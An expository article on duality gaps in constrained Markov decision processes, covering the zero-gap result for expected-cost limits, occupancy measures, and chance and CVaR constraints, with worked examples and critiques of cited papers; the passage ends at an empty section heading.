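# Duality gaps in Markov decision processes with chance and CVaR constraints

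## Constrained decision processes and why expected-cost limits have no duality gap

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, an agent observes a state and picks an action. The state and action determine a reward, a cost and the probabilities of the next state. A constrained MDP adds a requirement on the costs. For example, a delivery robot should make as many trips as it can without draining its battery, or a network should carry as much traffic as possible without long delays. Engineers use these models for electric grids, communication networks, robotics and finance.

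Write V(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, and C for the total cost along a single run. Both sums usually carry a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward or cost t steps ahead counts with weight γᵗ. C is a random variable, since the same policy can be cheap on one run and ruinous on the next. The classical constrained problem limits its mean:

maximise V(π) subject to E[C] ≤ d,

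where d is a cost budget. Call the optimum P, the primal value.

The usual way to solve this problem is to multiply the cost by a penalty weight, let the agent maximise reward minus this penalty, and then adjust the weight. Replacing the constraint with a penalty gives an ordinary MDP, which standard algorithms can solve. For some constraints, however, no weight reproduces the constrained optimum, and the resulting difference in value is the duality gap. The gap is zero for limits on expected cost, and the proof is short enough that one can check, for any other constraint, which steps still hold.

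Whether a problem with expected-cost limits has a duality gap depends on which policies the agent may use. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state. A memoryless policy also looks only at the current state, but it may randomise. A history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far. A mixed policy randomises once, when the agent draws one deterministic policy at the start of an episode and follows it to the end, as *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) describes.

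### Limits on the mean, on a probability and on the tail

A limit on E[C] permits occasional disasters, provided that cheap runs pay for them. Three other quantities deal with the bad runs directly.

A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad event, such as leaving a safe set of states or exceeding the budget. For the budget, the constraint is Pr(C > d) ≤ δ, where δ is a small allowed probability. The corresponding quantile of C, called value-at-risk (VaR) in finance, is the smallest level that C exceeds with probability at most δ. Requiring this quantile to be at most d is the same as requiring Pr(C > d) ≤ δ. Neither requirement limits how far a run can go over budget.

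Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) does. It is the average cost over the worst fraction δ of outcomes, and a CVaR limit requires that average to be at most some level κ. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, gave the formula that most later work uses:

CVaR(C) = min over η of { η + E[(C − η)⁺] / δ },

where (C − η)⁺ is the excess of C over η, or zero if there is none. (They index the tail by β = 1 − δ, so their 0.95 is δ = 0.05 here.) To see why the formula works, raise η slightly. The first term grows at rate 1 and the second shrinks at rate Pr(C > η)/δ, so the two balance where Pr(C > η) = δ, which is the quantile. At that η the expression equals the quantile plus the average excess over it, in other words the mean of the tail. It follows that CVaR is never below the quantile, and a policy whose CVaR is at most d also satisfies the chance constraint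 at d.

The 1999 derivation assumes a continuous loss distribution. In a finite model, the probability of a single outcome can straddle the edge of the tail. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extends the theory to such cases, where CVaR includes only as much of that probability as is needed to fill the worst fraction δ. Suppose that C is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The quantile jumps from 0 to 1 when q exceeds δ, while CVaR rises linearly as q/δ until it reaches 1 at q = δ, and stays there. With δ = 0.1 and q = 0.05, the quantile is 0 and CVaR is 0.5, because half of the worst tenth of runs have C = 1.

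### Pricing the constraint

Return to the limit on the mean. Its Lagrangian charges a price λ ≥ 0, the multiplier, for every unit by which expected cost exceeds the budget:

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ(E[C] − d).

For a fixed λ, maximising L over policies is an unconstrained MDP with per-step reward r − λc, plus the constant λd. Call the maximum g(λ). If a policy satisfies the constraint, its expected cost is at most d, so its value of L is at least its expected reward. Therefore g(λ) is an upper bound on the true optimum P for every λ ≥ 0. The dual value D is the lowest of these bounds, the minimum of g(λ) over λ ≥ 0, and the duality gap is D − P, which cannot be negative. Finding the best λ is easy in principle because g is a maximum of functions that are linear in λ, hence convex, and has only as many variables as there are constraints.

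A one-step example, invented for illustration and not drawn from any paper, will serve for all the constraints discussed later. There is one state and one decision. Action A has reward 0 and cost 0; action B has reward 1 and cost 1. The agent plays B with probability q, so V = q and E[C] = q. With the constraint E[C] ≤ 0.5 the best choice is q = 0.5, and P = 0.5. The Lagrangian is

L = q − λ(q − 0.5) = q(1 − λ) + 0.5λ.

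If the multiplier λ is below 1, the maximising policy always plays B and the bound is 1 − 0.5λ. If λ is above 1, the policy always plays A and the bound is 0.5λ. The bound is lowest at λ = 1, where D = 0.5 equals the constrained optimum, so the duality gap is zero.

Let v(b) be the best reward achievable when the expected cost may be at most b. This is the perturbation function, and P = v(d). In the example, v rises linearly from 0 at b = 0 to 1 at b = 1 and is flat afterwards. (For a negative budget no policy is feasible, and v is minus infinity by convention.) A multiplier λ corresponds to a line of slope λ that lies on or above the graph of v, and g(λ) is the height of the lowest such line at b = d. The dual value is therefore the lowest height at d that any line of non-negative slope can reach while staying on or above the graph. If v is concave, as it would be with decreasing returns,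 some such line touches the graph at d and the gap is zero, except possibly at the edge of the feasible budgets. If v lies below a chord at d, no such line can touch the graph there, and the gap is the vertical distance from v(d) to the highest such chord.

### The zero-gap theorem

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that P = D for discounted problems with any number of expected-value constraints, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds. Slater's condition requires a policy that satisfies every constraint with strict inequality. In the one-step example, always playing A is such a policy, since its expected cost is 0 and the limit is 0.5. They assume compact, continuous sets of states and actions, and they write the constraints as lower limits on auxiliary rewards, which are equivalent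 to upper limits on costs.

The theorem may seem surprising because expected reward is not a concave function of the policy. In a second invented example, an agent earns 1 only if it chooses "go" at both of two steps, and "stop" ends the run with nothing. If it chooses "go" with probability x at each step, its expected reward is x². That is 1 for always going and 0 for never going, but only 0.25 for the policy halfway between them, where a concave function would be at least 0.5. Paternain and colleagues avoid this problem by describing policies in different coordinates.

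The new coordinates are occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair,

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where the factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to one. Total expected reward is then the sum of r(s, a)ρ(s, a) over all pairs, divided by 1 − γ, and expected cost is the same sum with c in place of r. (In continuous spaces the sums become integrals, and the boundedness of the rewards is what permits swapping the sum over time with the expectation.) Both quantities are linear in ρ. All the nonlinearity of the original problem sits in the map from policies to occupancy measures, and neither the objective nor the constraint needs that map any longer.

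The next step is that the set of occupancy measures is convex: the average of any two is the occupancy measure of some policy. Paternain and colleagues take this from a 1988 paper by Vivek Borkar. For a finite MDP one can see it directly. A non-negative ρ is an occupancy measure exactly when the flow into each state balances the flow out,

Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ p(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a) for every state s′,

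with μ the distribution of the starting state and p the transition probabilities. These are linear equations, and an average of two solutions is again a solution. To recover a memoryless policy from ρ, divide ρ(s, a) by the total frequency of state s; the result is the probability of playing a in s.

Naive averaging failed in the go/stop task because a memoryless policy that matches an average has to weight each original policy's action probabilities at a state by how often that policy reaches the state. With this recipe, averaging the occupancy measures of "always go" and "always stop" gives a policy that goes with probability 0.5 at the first state and probability 1 at the second, since only "always go" reaches the second state. That policy earns 0.5, the average of what the two original policies earn.

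It follows that v is concave. Let π₁ and π₂ be the best policies for budgets b₁ and b₂. Because the set of occupancy measures is convex, some policy has the average of their occupancy measures with weights m and 1 − m. Cost and reward are linear in the occupancy measure, so this policy's expected cost is at most mb₁ + (1 − m)b₂ and its reward is exactly mv(b₁) + (1 − m)v(b₂). The best policy for the budget mb₁ + (1 − m)b₂ does at least as well, so v(mb₁ + (1 − m)b₂) ≥ mv(b₁) + (1 − m)v(b₂), which is the definition of concavity. If one of the budgets is infeasible, the right side is minus infinity and the inequality holds trivially.

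A concave function can still jump at the boundary of the region where it is finite, and at a jump its supporting lines may all stay above its actual value. Slater's condition keeps d away from that boundary. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) spells out this step for a related minimisation problem. By the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, the exact requirement there is that the convex perturbation function be lower semicontinuous at the unperturbed problem. Strict feasibility is sufficient, because a finite convex function is continuous in the interior of its domain. With the signs reversed for a maximisation, the same argument gives a line that touches v at d. Its slope is an optimal multiplier, and D = P.

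In a published conference review of *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), the reviewer complained that the theorem assumes its conclusion, because textbooks already show that Slater's condition gives a zero gap. But the textbook result is for convex problems, and without convexity Slater's condition does not guarantee a zero gap, as the deterministic version of the one-step example will show. The main step in the proof is establishing concavity. After the authors' reply, the reviewer conceded that the result is not trivial, but still considered the existence of a feasible policy a strong assumption when the designer may set the limits freely.

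### What was known before 2019, and what the paper added

In a finite MDP, the steps above turn the constrained problem into a linear programme that maximises a linear function of ρ subject to the flow equations and one more linear inequality for the budget. A linear programme with a feasible solution and a finite optimum has no duality gap, so the values agree here even without Slater's condition. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, extended this approach to countably infinite state spaces and to total expected cost, of which discounted cost is a special case. Under suitable conditions, he found no gap between the linear programme and its dual, and he also gave a second linear programme that computes optimal mixed policies. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma,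 Chen and colleagues, 2025) credits the standard zero-gap result to Altman's 1999 work. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) gives a finite-horizon version, in which the occupancy measures form a polytope and the reward and constraints are affine functions on it, but does not claim that this part is new.

The 2019 theorem thus mostly restates older theory for continuous spaces in the language of perturbation functions. The more distinctive contribution by Paternain and colleagues concerns parameterized policies, such as neural networks, which cannot represent every memoryless policy exactly. Restricting the agent to such a class generally destroys convexity and creates a duality gap, and they bound the size of that gap.

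They call a parametrisation ε-universal if, for every policy π, it contains a policy whose action probabilities in each state differ from those of π by at most ε in total. The resulting error in the state-action distribution grows at most linearly over time, because the error at step t is at most ε plus the error at step t − 1, and so at most (t + 1)ε. The discounted average of these bounds is ε/(1 − γ), so the occupancy measures differ by at most that much. From this the paper concludes that the dual value of the parametrised problem is at most a constant times ε/(1 − γ) below P. The constant depends on the sizes of the rewards and on the optimal multipliers of a slightly tightened version of the problem, so it grows when the constraints can be satisfied only by a small margin.

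That rate is correct for values normalised by 1 − γ, which are per-step averages. The paper states its problem in plain discounted sums, which are larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), and its proof drops this factor when it writes the Lagrangian in terms of occupancy measures. For plain sums the error is of order ε/(1 − γ)². Even the smaller rate can be weak. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the ratio ε/(1 − γ) is 1, which makes the bound uninformative for normalised rewards between 0 and 1. The same reviewer noted that discount factors are usually close to 1, and thought it an exaggeration to say that parametrisation loses almost nothing. The result is best read as a statement about the limit, in which the gap goes to zero as the class gets richer for a fixed γ.

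The paper's one experiment is consistent with this reading. An agent crosses a gridworld by either of two bridges, one short but unsafe, and must avoid the unsafe bridge with probability 99%. When Paternain and colleagues used a shortest-path algorithm to maximise the Lagrangian exactly for each value of the multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. With a single approximate policy update per multiplier value, it shrank more slowly. They then grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, requiring the policy to act the same way throughout each block, and the gap grew with block size. With very coarse blocks, the agent failed to learn a successful policy.

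### Why the policy class matters

The proof uses convexity once, to turn an average of two occupancy measures back into a policy. Without randomisation, this step can fail. In the one-step example, a deterministic agent can choose only q = 0 or q = 1, and under E[C] ≤ 0.5 it must play A, so P = 0. The dual value D is still 0.5, because the Lagrangian's maximiser was already deterministic at every multiplier other than 1, and at 1 both actions do equally well. The gap is therefore 0.5, even though A satisfies the constraint strictly. Geometrically, v is now a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at b = 1, and the chord across the step has height 0.5 at the budget.

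For a discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions, the attainable combinations of expected reward and expected cost form the convex hull of those that deterministic policies attain. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, recall this fact and prove a much more general version for models that have arbitrary measurable state spaces and eventually stop producing rewards and costs, in a sense that is uniform over policies. If there are k expected totals, a memoryless policy that randomises among at most k + 1 deterministic ones can match the totals of any policy, including one with memory. Under continuity and compactness conditions, earlier results that they cite show that n + 1 deterministic policies are enough for an optimum under n constraints. With one constraint, at most two are needed, as in the one-step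 example, where the optimum is an even mixture of A and B.

Many engineers nevertheless want deterministic policies, since a safety-critical controller that randomizes its actions is hard to certify or even explain. Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, note that in finite models such policies can be suboptimal under constraints and that finding the best one is NP-complete. They prove that in continuous spaces with discounted, bounded rewards, the duality gap also closes for deterministic policies under two assumptions. The process must be non-atomic, meaning that neither the starting distribution nor any transition puts positive probability on a single state, and some deterministic policy must satisfy the constraint by a margin ξ > 0.

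Non-atomicity helps because a deterministic policy can use noise in the state to randomize its actions. Suppose the one-step example begins with a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which the agent sees and which affects neither reward nor cost. The rule "play B if the number is below 0.5" is deterministic but plays B half the time. For the general case, Rozada and colleagues rely on a theorem of Feinberg and Piunovskiy that in non-atomic models deterministic policies attain the same set of reward-and-cost pairs as all policies, and that this set is convex. The occupancy measures of deterministic policies still do not form a convex set, but the argument for the concavity of v needs only the set of pairs to be convex. Models with Gaussian disturbances, which are common for physical systems, satisfy the non-atomicity assumption, but gridworlds and board games do not.

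The margin ξ also bounds the multiplier. If a policy π̄ satisfies the constraint with margin ξ, then its Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier λ* is at least V(π̄) + λ*ξ and at most D = P. Hence λ* ≤ (P − V(π̄))/ξ. In the one-step example, taking A as π̄ gives the bound (0.5 − 0)/0.5 = 1, which equals the actual multiplier.

A duality gap can also appear when every memoryless policy is available, if the quantities in the problem are no longer linear. Ma and colleagues study robust constrained MDPs, in which the transition probabilities are uncertain and the agent plans for the worst case in both reward and constraint. Their counterexample has two states. The agent earns reward in the first, but the constraint requires visits to the second, and the agent does not know how reliably one of its actions leads there from the first. The worst case for the reward is that this action nearly always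 works, while the worst case for the constraint is that it often fails. Because the two worst-case values come from different transition models, no single occupancy measure yields both. The optimal value is then a convex function of the required constraint level and lies below its chord, which creates a gap. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* enlarges the policy class to include mixed policies, which restores strong duality under Slater's condition.

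Chance and CVaR constraints depend on the probability distribution of the total cost C. The occupancy measure determines every expected total, but not this distribution. Suppose the agent chooses between A and B twice, without discounting. It can toss one coin and play the same action both times, or toss a fresh coin at each step. Either way, it plays B with probability 0.5 at each step and has an expected total cost of 1. The total is 2 with probability 0.5 under the single toss, but with probability 0.25 under fresh tosses. A limit on Pr(C > 1) can therefore allow one policy and rule out the other even though their occupancy measures are identical, so it cannot be expressed as a constraint on those measures, linear or otherwise.

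Paternain and colleagues' zero-gap result covers limits on expected sums, and *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) reuses the proof with an indicator of safety in place of the cost. A constraint that is not an expected sum over the original states may become one in other coordinates, such as the occupancy measure of an augmented state that also records whether a failure has occurred, or the probability distribution of total cost. Whether the argument extends to a given constraint therefore depends on whether the constraint is linear on some convex set and whether the policies available to the agent can attain every point in that set.

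## Staying in a safe set with a required probability

Many control tasks come with a set of states that the system should not leave. An aircraft should keep its distance from other traffic, and a fish stock should stay above the level from which it can recover. If the dynamics are random, the controller can often promise this only with some probability. A joint chance constraint limits the probability that the system leaves the safe set at any point during the run. With N steps and a safe set A, the problem is

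maximise V(π) subject to F(π) ≤ δ, where F(π) = Pr(sₖ ∉ A for some k ≤ N).

Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, distinguish a limit on the failure probability F from a stage-wise constraint, which limits Pr(sₖ ∉ A) separately at each step k. A stage-wise limit is a limit on an expected cost, with a cost of 1 if the state at step k is unsafe, so the zero-gap argument for expected costs covers it. But it is a weak form of safety. With a limit of 0.5 at each of two steps, a policy can fail on every run, half the time at one step and half the time at the other. Schmid and colleagues argue that over a finite horizon a safety guarantee should normally apply to the whole trajectory.

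### Two risky choices

In another invented example, an agent passes through two junctions. At each one it can take a safe road, which earns nothing, or a risky road, which earns 1 and always passes through an unsafe state. The two roads then rejoin. The failure probability must be at most 0.5.

As with total cost in the repeated choice between A and B, the ordinary occupancy measure does not determine F, so F cannot be linear in it. An agent that takes the risky road with probability 0.5 at each of the two junctions fails with probability 0.5 if it uses one coin toss for both choices, and 0.75 if it tosses again at the second.

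A memoryless agent has to randomize independently at each junction. If it takes the risky road with probability p at the first junction and q at the second, then V = p + q and F = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − pq. Under F ≤ 0.5, its best choice is p = q = 1 − √0.5 ≈ 0.293, which gives P ≈ 0.586.

The dual value D is found by maximising the Lagrangian p + q − λ(p + q − pq − 0.5) over p and q, then minimising the result over λ ≥ 0. The Lagrangian is linear in p for fixed q and in q for fixed p, so some deterministic choice maximises it. Never taking the risky road gives 0.5λ, and always taking it gives 2 − 0.5λ. Taking it once is never better than taking it twice. The larger of 0.5λ and 2 − 0.5λ is smallest at λ = 2, where both equal 1. So D = 1 and the duality gap is about 0.414, even though Slater's condition holds because the agent can avoid failure altogether.

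The gap comes from the shape of the perturbation function. With a general limit b on the failure probability, the best memoryless value is v(b) = 2 − 2√(1 − b). Zero-gap duality needs this function to be concave, but it is convex, and at b = 0.5 it lies 0.414 below the chord from (0, 0) to (1, 2). The gap exists even though the pairs (p, q) with F ≤ 0.5 form a convex set in this example, because the dual value depends on how the optimum changes with the limit, not only on what is feasible at one limit.

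If the agent can remember whether it has already failed, it can take the risky road at the first junction with probability 0.5, and at the second junction only if it has failed. This gives F = 0.5 and V = 1. A run earns at most 2 and only failed runs earn anything, so V ≤ 2F and no policy does better. Memory therefore raises the optimum to the dual value, and the gap is zero.

### Why dynamic programming fails on the original state

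Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step and computes the best value attainable from each state onwards. This requires the past to matter only through the current state, which holds when maximising only the reward or only the probability of staying safe. The probability of staying safe is the expected product of N + 1 indicators, one per visited state, which a backward recursion can multiply one step at a time. An agent maximising only this probability does not need to remember earlier states, because after a failure the product is zero and no later action can change it.

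The Lagrangian combines a sum of rewards with λ times this product. After a failure, later actions still affect the rewards but not the product. In the example with λ = 2, taking the risky road at the second junction changes the Lagrangian by 1 − 2 = −1 if the run has been safe, and by +1 if it has already failed. The agent is at the same junction in both cases, so no single value for that junction can be right for both.

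Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, point out that the best action in a state also depends on the failure probability in the rest of the policy, because risk taken on one branch uses up the allowance for the others. They put a separate constraint on each history, and together these constraints guarantee the overall limit, though this loses a few percent of value on average. A multiplier instead applies the same penalty for failure on every branch, but it cannot record the past.

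Not every chance-constrained problem needs such a record. In covariance steering, where the controller shapes the mean and spread of the state's distribution, *On the Optimality of Markovian Policies for Chance-Constrained Covariance Steering* (2026) shows that under a mild assumption on the constraints a deterministic memoryless policy can reproduce the trajectories of the optimal history-dependent one. Nor is extra memory necessary if the run stops at failure, since the final state then shows what happened. (Over infinite horizons, time-invariant policies can still fall far short in that case, as Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, prove.)

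### The failure flag and the priced problem

Schmid and colleagues add one binary variable to the state. They set it to 1 while the trajectory is safe; the description here uses its complement, a failure flag f, and maximises reward where they minimise cost. The flag starts at 0 if the initial state is safe, and then

fₖ₊₁ = 1 if fₖ = 1 or sₖ₊₁ ∉ A, and fₖ₊₁ = 0 otherwise.

Once the flag is 1, it stays 1, so its final value f_N is 1 exactly when the trajectory has left the safe set at some point. Therefore F(π) = E[f_N], and the joint chance constraint becomes a limit on an expected terminal cost. This expectation is linear in the occupancy measure of the augmented state (s, f). *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) notes the same substitution for finite horizons, then modifies the flag for infinite ones.

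For a fixed multiplier λ, the Lagrangian is an ordinary finite-horizon MDP in which the agent pays λ once if it fails. Dynamic programming solves it with the recursion

J_N(s, f) = r_N(s) − λf,

Jₖ(s, f) = max over a of { rₖ(s, a) + E[Jₖ₊₁(s′, f′)] },

and the upper bound is g(λ) = J₀(s₀, f₀) + λδ. In the two-junction example, the value at the second junction is 1 − λ with the flag set and max(1 − λ, 0) with the flag clear. At the first junction the risky road is worth 1 + (1 − λ) = 2 − λ, and the safe road max(1 − λ, 0). Hence g(λ) = max(2 − λ, 0) + 0.5λ, which is lowest at λ = 2 with g(2) = 1.

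Schmid and colleagues prove that for each λ some deterministic policy on the augmented state attains the maximum in this recursion. Randomisation therefore has no benefit when λ is fixed, and is useful only for meeting the limit δ exactly. The proof assumes that the action set is compact, that transition probabilities and per-step costs vary continuously with the action, and that costs are non-negative. Finite models always meet the compactness and continuity conditions.

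### Mixing two policies

At λ = 2 in the example, "always risky" and "always safe" both maximise the Lagrangian. The first has failure probability 1 and the second 0, and neither solves the constrained problem. Choosing between them with a fair coin flip before the run solves it.

Mixing policies averages F and V with the same weights, so, as with expected costs, the pairs (F, V) that mixed policies attain form exactly the convex hull of the pairs for deterministic policies. Every history-dependent randomised policy is equivalent to some mixed policy, so this hull contains every pair the agent can attain. Its upper edge, which gives the best V for each limit on F, is concave, unlike the memoryless agent's curve.

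Schmid and colleagues also claim, incorrectly, that mixing two deterministic policies is enough to reach any point of the hull because the hull is two-dimensional. In the example, the deterministic policies attain only the pairs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2), and reaching a point inside that triangle requires mixing all three. Their main result still holds because an optimal policy lies on the edge of the hull, where two are enough.

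That result is strong duality, P = D, provided a finite optimal multiplier λ* exists. Some mixture of at most two deterministic policies on the augmented state, each optimal for the Lagrangian at λ*, then solves the original problem. If only one deterministic policy is optimal at λ*, as happens when the edge of the hull is strictly curved, that policy solves the problem by itself.

Before solving the constrained problem, one can compute the safest policy and the policy with the highest reward. If even the safest policy fails with probability above δ, the problem is infeasible. If the highest-reward policy fails with probability at most δ, the constraint does not bind and λ = 0 works. A finite multiplier may not exist when δ equals the smallest attainable failure probability. Schmid and colleagues sketch a case in which policies arbitrarily close to that minimum all earn more reward, by a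 fixed amount, than the only policy that attains it. Then for any finite λ, some slightly less safe policy is still better. Slater's condition rules out this jump at the smallest feasible δ.

A finite model has no such jump, because the hull is a polygon and a steep enough line touches its end point. In other cases, the failure probability of the policy π_λ that is optimal at multiplier λ exceeds the minimum by at most (V(π_λ) − V(π_safe))/λ, where π_safe is the safest policy. If π_safe has finite cost, this excess goes to zero as λ grows.

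### Computing the multiplier

Raising λ never makes the optimal policy less safe, so Schmid and colleagues can search for λ* by bisection. The initial lower end is 0. For the upper end they use

(V_max − V_safe) / (δ − F_min),

where V_max is the highest unconstrained reward, and V_safe and F_min belong to the safest policy. This is the earlier bound on the multiplier in terms of a strictly feasible policy, with V_max in place of the unknown optimum. In the example it gives (2 − 0)/(0.5 − 0) = 4, twice the true value.

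At each stage the algorithm has a price λ₋ that is too low, with a policy whose failure probability F₋ exceeds δ, and a price λ₊ that is high enough, with a policy whose failure probability F₊ is at most δ. It solves the priced problem at the midpoint and replaces one end, depending on whether the new policy is safe enough. When it stops, it draws the safer policy with probability

p = (F₋ − δ) / (F₋ − F₊)

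and the other one with probability 1 − p, so that the mixture fails with probability exactly δ. The reward of this mixture falls short of the optimum by at most

p(1 − p)(λ₊ − λ₋)(F₋ − F₊).

To see why, note that the two policies are points on the edge of the hull. The mixture lies on the chord between them, and the true optimum lies above that chord but below the two lines of slopes λ₊ and λ₋ that touch the hull at its ends. The largest possible distance between the chord and those lines at δ is the expression above. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4 and the interval halves each time, the error after M steps is at most a quarter of the initial interval divided by 2^M. Starting from the interval [0, 4], ten steps guarantee an error below 0.001. (In the example the mixture is optimal from the start, because the policies at λ = 0 and λ = 4 are already the right two.)

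The flag adds little computation. Once it is set, the constraint no longer affects the agent's decisions, so the agent maximises reward alone. The resulting policy is the same for every multiplier λ, and the algorithm computes it only once. For each new λ, the algorithm re-solves only the states where the flag is clear, all of which lie inside the safe set.

Bisection reaches the exact optimum only in the limit. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, replace bisection with two linear programmes, which are exact for finite models. The first treats both λ and the value functions J as unknowns and returns λ*. Its value functions are guaranteed to be correct only at the starting state, so the second programme holds λ* fixed and puts positive weight on every augmented state to recover the rest. From these results the method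 finds the lowest-cost and the safest of the policies that are optimal at λ*, and mixes the two. The paper assumes a strictly feasible policy with finite cost, which guarantees a finite λ*. It also extends the flag to three values (failed, under way and succeeded) for tasks where the agent must reach a target without first leaving the safe set.

In one simulation by Schmid and colleagues, a vehicle has to reach a target region with probability at least 0.6 at the lowest expected cost. At λ*, the lowest-cost optimal policy succeeds with probability 0.517 at a cost of 10.45, and the safest succeeds with probability 0.640 at a cost of 13.57. Mixing the two gives a success probability of 0.600 at a cost of 12.55. These figures, like the zero duality gap, apply to a model discretised into a coarse grid. When they ran the same policy on the continuous dynamics, it succeeded only about 56% of the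 time.

### Policy classes that keep a gap

The flag does not close the gap if the agent cannot randomise. A deterministic agent in the two-junction example has failure probability 0 or 1, with or without the flag. Under the limit of 0.5 it must always take the safe road, so P = 0 while D is still 1. A random signal that the agent can observe would close the gap, just as noise in the state can replace a coin toss for expected-cost limits.

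Many practical controllers are even more restricted. An open-loop controller, for example, fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance, regardless of the states it visits. Schmid and colleagues mention a published predictive controller of this kind and suggest that the set of cost-safety pairs it can attain may not be convex, which would leave a duality gap. They add that drawing the action sequence at random from several candidates could remove the gap. This works in the two-junction example, where a fair draw between "risky, risky" and "safe, safe" attains the optimum of 1. The agent needs no flag because it can infer from the sequence it drew whether it failed at the first junction.

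That convenience disappears once failure depends on chance. Change the example so that an accident makes the run unsafe with probability 0.5 whatever the agent does. One junction then follows, and the limit is δ = 0.75. With a flag, the agent takes the risky road after every accident and half the time otherwise, so V = 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Without a flag, it must take the risky road with a fixed probability q. Then F = 0.5 + 0.5q, so the limit requires q ≤ 0.5, and V is at most 0.5. Both V and F are linear in q, so the flagless problem has no duality gap, yet its optimum is a third below the 0.75 achievable with a flag. Even with a zero gap, the multiplier finds only the best policy in the chosen class, and a larger class may contain a better one.

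### Deliberate failure, and a different objective

The optimal policy in the two-junction example is rather unattractive. On half of its runs the agent sets out to fail, and after failing once it takes the risky road again because another failure carries no further penalty. Schmid and colleagues raise this objection to their own formulation, calling such policies "controversial" for many applications. In their fishery simulation, the stock must stay above a critical level with probability 0.75, and in high-risk situations the optimal policy tries to catch whatever fish remain. They think the formulation suits tasks that restart from the same state after N steps, that the agent repeats indefinitely, and in which the constraint becomes irrelevant once violated.

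Penalising every unsafe step discourages this behaviour, but it replaces the probability of failure with a different quantity. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, keep the probability and change the objective, minimising the cost of safe runs only. They accept the standard formulation where violations are reversible, as when an office is a few degrees too warm. It makes less sense for an airline, because saving fuel on a flight that crashes is no benefit.

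Write K for the non-negative operating cost of a run, which is what the agent now minimises. The new formulation chooses a policy together with a weight a between 0 and 1 for each possible trajectory:

minimise E[aK] subject to E[a · 1(safe)] ≥ 1 − δ,

where 1(safe) is 1 for a safe trajectory and 0 for an unsafe one. Setting a = 1 everywhere gives back the standard problem. With a free choice of a, an unsafe run contributes nothing to the constraint and can only add cost, so its best weight is 0, and a cheap failure no longer lowers the objective.

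For a given multiplier λ, the best weight is 1 for safe runs that cost less than λ and 0 for all others. (The paper's derivation gives the threshold as λδ because it also multiplies the constant 1 − δ by a, but the problem it finally solves implies λ.) High-cost safe runs are deliberately excluded because, if every safe run had to count, the agent could lower the objective by steering a run that was becoming high-cost into the unsafe set.

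The weight now also depends on the run's accumulated cost, so the failure flag is no longer enough. Schmid and colleagues add this cost to the state and introduce a final artificial decision to count the run or discard it. Both expectations then depend only on the final augmented state and that decision, so the problem is again a constrained MDP. Their main theorem, headed "Strong Duality", proves that if the problem is feasible and suitable continuity conditions hold, an optimal memoryless policy exists on the augmented state and solves the original problem. It does not prove that the duality gap is zero, which their derivation assumes. That assumption is justified if some finite-cost policy satisfies the constraint strictly, because both expectations are linear in the augmented occupancy measure and the concavity argument applies.

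The 2026 formulation removes the incentive to fail, but it does not always favor the safer policy. In the paper's one-step example, one action has cost 0 and always fails, while the other has cost 1 and is safe half the time. The required probability of safety is 0.25. Under the standard objective, the only optimal policy chooses the costly action half the time. Under the new objective, that policy is still optimal, but so is a policy that always chooses the costly action and counts only half of the safe runs toward the requirement. The second policy's actual probability of safety is 0.5, twice that of the first.

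To break such ties, Schmid and colleagues propose a second optimisation that holds E[aK] at its optimum and maximises E[a · 1(safe)]. As written, this does not break the tie in their example, because every safe run there costs 1, so fixing E[aK] at 0.25 also fixes E[a · 1(safe)] at 0.25. Maximising the total probability of safe runs, counted or not, under the original constraint would select the safer policy. Schmid and colleagues report no measurable ambiguity in problems with more steps.

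The simulations compare the two objectives for a vehicle that must reach a target past obstacles with probability 0.6 while using as little propulsion as possible. Under the standard policy, the vehicle often stays near the start and abandons the target, which uses almost no propulsion. On the remaining runs, it takes a long, cautious route. Raising the required probability makes the vehicle abandon the target less often but doesn't change how much propulsion a successful run uses. In effect, the policy chooses at random between two plans, as the coin toss does in the two-junction example.

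The new policy attempts the task every time and passes closer to the obstacles. In the four environments tested, this lowered the average cost of successful runs by 1% to 24%. The average cost over all runs rose in every environment, from 9.46 to 11.39 in one of them, because failed runs now use propulsion too. The additional state variable also requires a lot of computation. The grid needed 225 levels of accumulated cost for each of 2,500 positions, and solving the Lagrangian problem for a single multiplier took 80 to 110 seconds.

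## Safe-set constraints over infinite horizons and in continuous time

With N steps, the failure flag at the last step shows whether the run has failed. A process that runs forever has no last step, and a process in continuous time can leave the safe set at any moment. Zero-gap theorems exist for both settings. The infinite-horizon proof mixes policies, as in the finite case, while the continuous-time proof instead requires the failure probability to change continuously with the multiplier.

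### A limit on ever failing

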